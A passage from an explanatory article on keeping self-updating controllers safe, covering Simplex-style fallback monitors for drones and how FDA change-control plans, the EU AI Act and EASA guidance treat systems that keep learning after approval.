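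The switch also depends on an estimate of a that matches the drone's current braking ability. If a heavy load cut braking to 4 m/s² and nothing else changed, the required distance would rise to 5.6 m. The monitor needs accurate measurements too, and a faulty position sensor could give wrong readings to the monitor and both controllers at once. The advanced controller must not be able to change the monitor, the simpler controller or the limits they use. There must also be a safe state to reach, which is easier for a drone that can hover than for an aircraft that has to keep moving.

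Learning cannot replace this fallback. After each hardware change, Ren and colleagues' drone tracked poorly until its first update. Each update took about nine seconds to compute, and even at 2 m/s a drone travels about 18 m in that time.

Like the Safe-L2O guard described earlier, Simplex falls back on a hand-written procedure. But Safe-L2O can check a proposed step and reject it before it takes effect. In a physical system, the advanced controller has already moved the drone by the time the monitor measures the result, so the margin has to cover that movement.

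The architecture protects only the constraint that the monitor checks. A delivery drone could meet its safety constraint by hovering all day without delivering anything. For the sensor monitor, a fallback could take over if the learned alarm responded too slowly, but it would not detect an alarm model that quickly reported every sensor as healthy when some were faulty.

### Medical devices in the United States

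Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, which is a problem when the product keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval in advance for some changes. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency finalized its guidance for devices that use AI.

The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan has a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for releasing an update. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. The guidance allows for both automatic and manual changes.

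A plan could clearly cover changes to task parameters, such as retraining a heart monitor's model on data from new patients. It could probably also cover a narrow change to the learning strategy. For example, the manufacturer might list three step sizes, explain how the device would choose among them, and test all three before release.

An agent that could rewrite its own improvement code would be much harder to fit into a plan. The guidance recommends that a plan contain specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and nobody can describe open-ended code changes in advance. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission, so a device could not revise its own protocol under that authorisation. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that does not follow it has to persuade the FDA that its approach meets the law.

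### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its main technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, the provider must check it against these requirements in a *conformity assessment*. Once these duties apply, Article 43 will require a new assessment after any substantial modification.

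The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. An unplanned change counts only if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

This wording does not distinguish between task parameters and the learning strategy. A provider could therefore document an outer loop that chose among tested step sizes, along with limits on the resulting performance. Because the wording refers to performance, describing the code that makes changes may not be enough if the provider cannot also say how well the changed system will work. A provider would have difficulty doing this for a system that invents new update rules.

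Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to deal with any such *feedback loops*. The sensor monitor has a feedback loop because it affects inspections. An office monitor would probably not be high-risk, but a tool that helped choose job applicants could have the same problem if it learned only from the people the employer hired.

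The duty applies to learning at any level, so an outer loop that compares strategies using the same biased records would also need attention, such as random inspections. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans can also contribute to a system's robustness, and these could include a Simplex-style fallback.

### Aviation

European aviation guidance is stricter about learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and it excludes learning in operation. The paper offers guidance to applicants and is not a regulation.

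Neural-Fly would fall between the categories because its neural network is frozen but its coefficients change throughout the flight. Engineers have long used adaptive control with adjustable coefficients, so an applicant might argue that the learned part of the controller stays fixed. That argument would be much harder to make for He and colleagues' controller, which updates its weights in flight.

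A developer could still change the learning strategy between versions by retraining the model on the ground, freezing it and submitting it for approval. The 2024 paper sets out no route to approval for a controller that revises its own update rule in flight.
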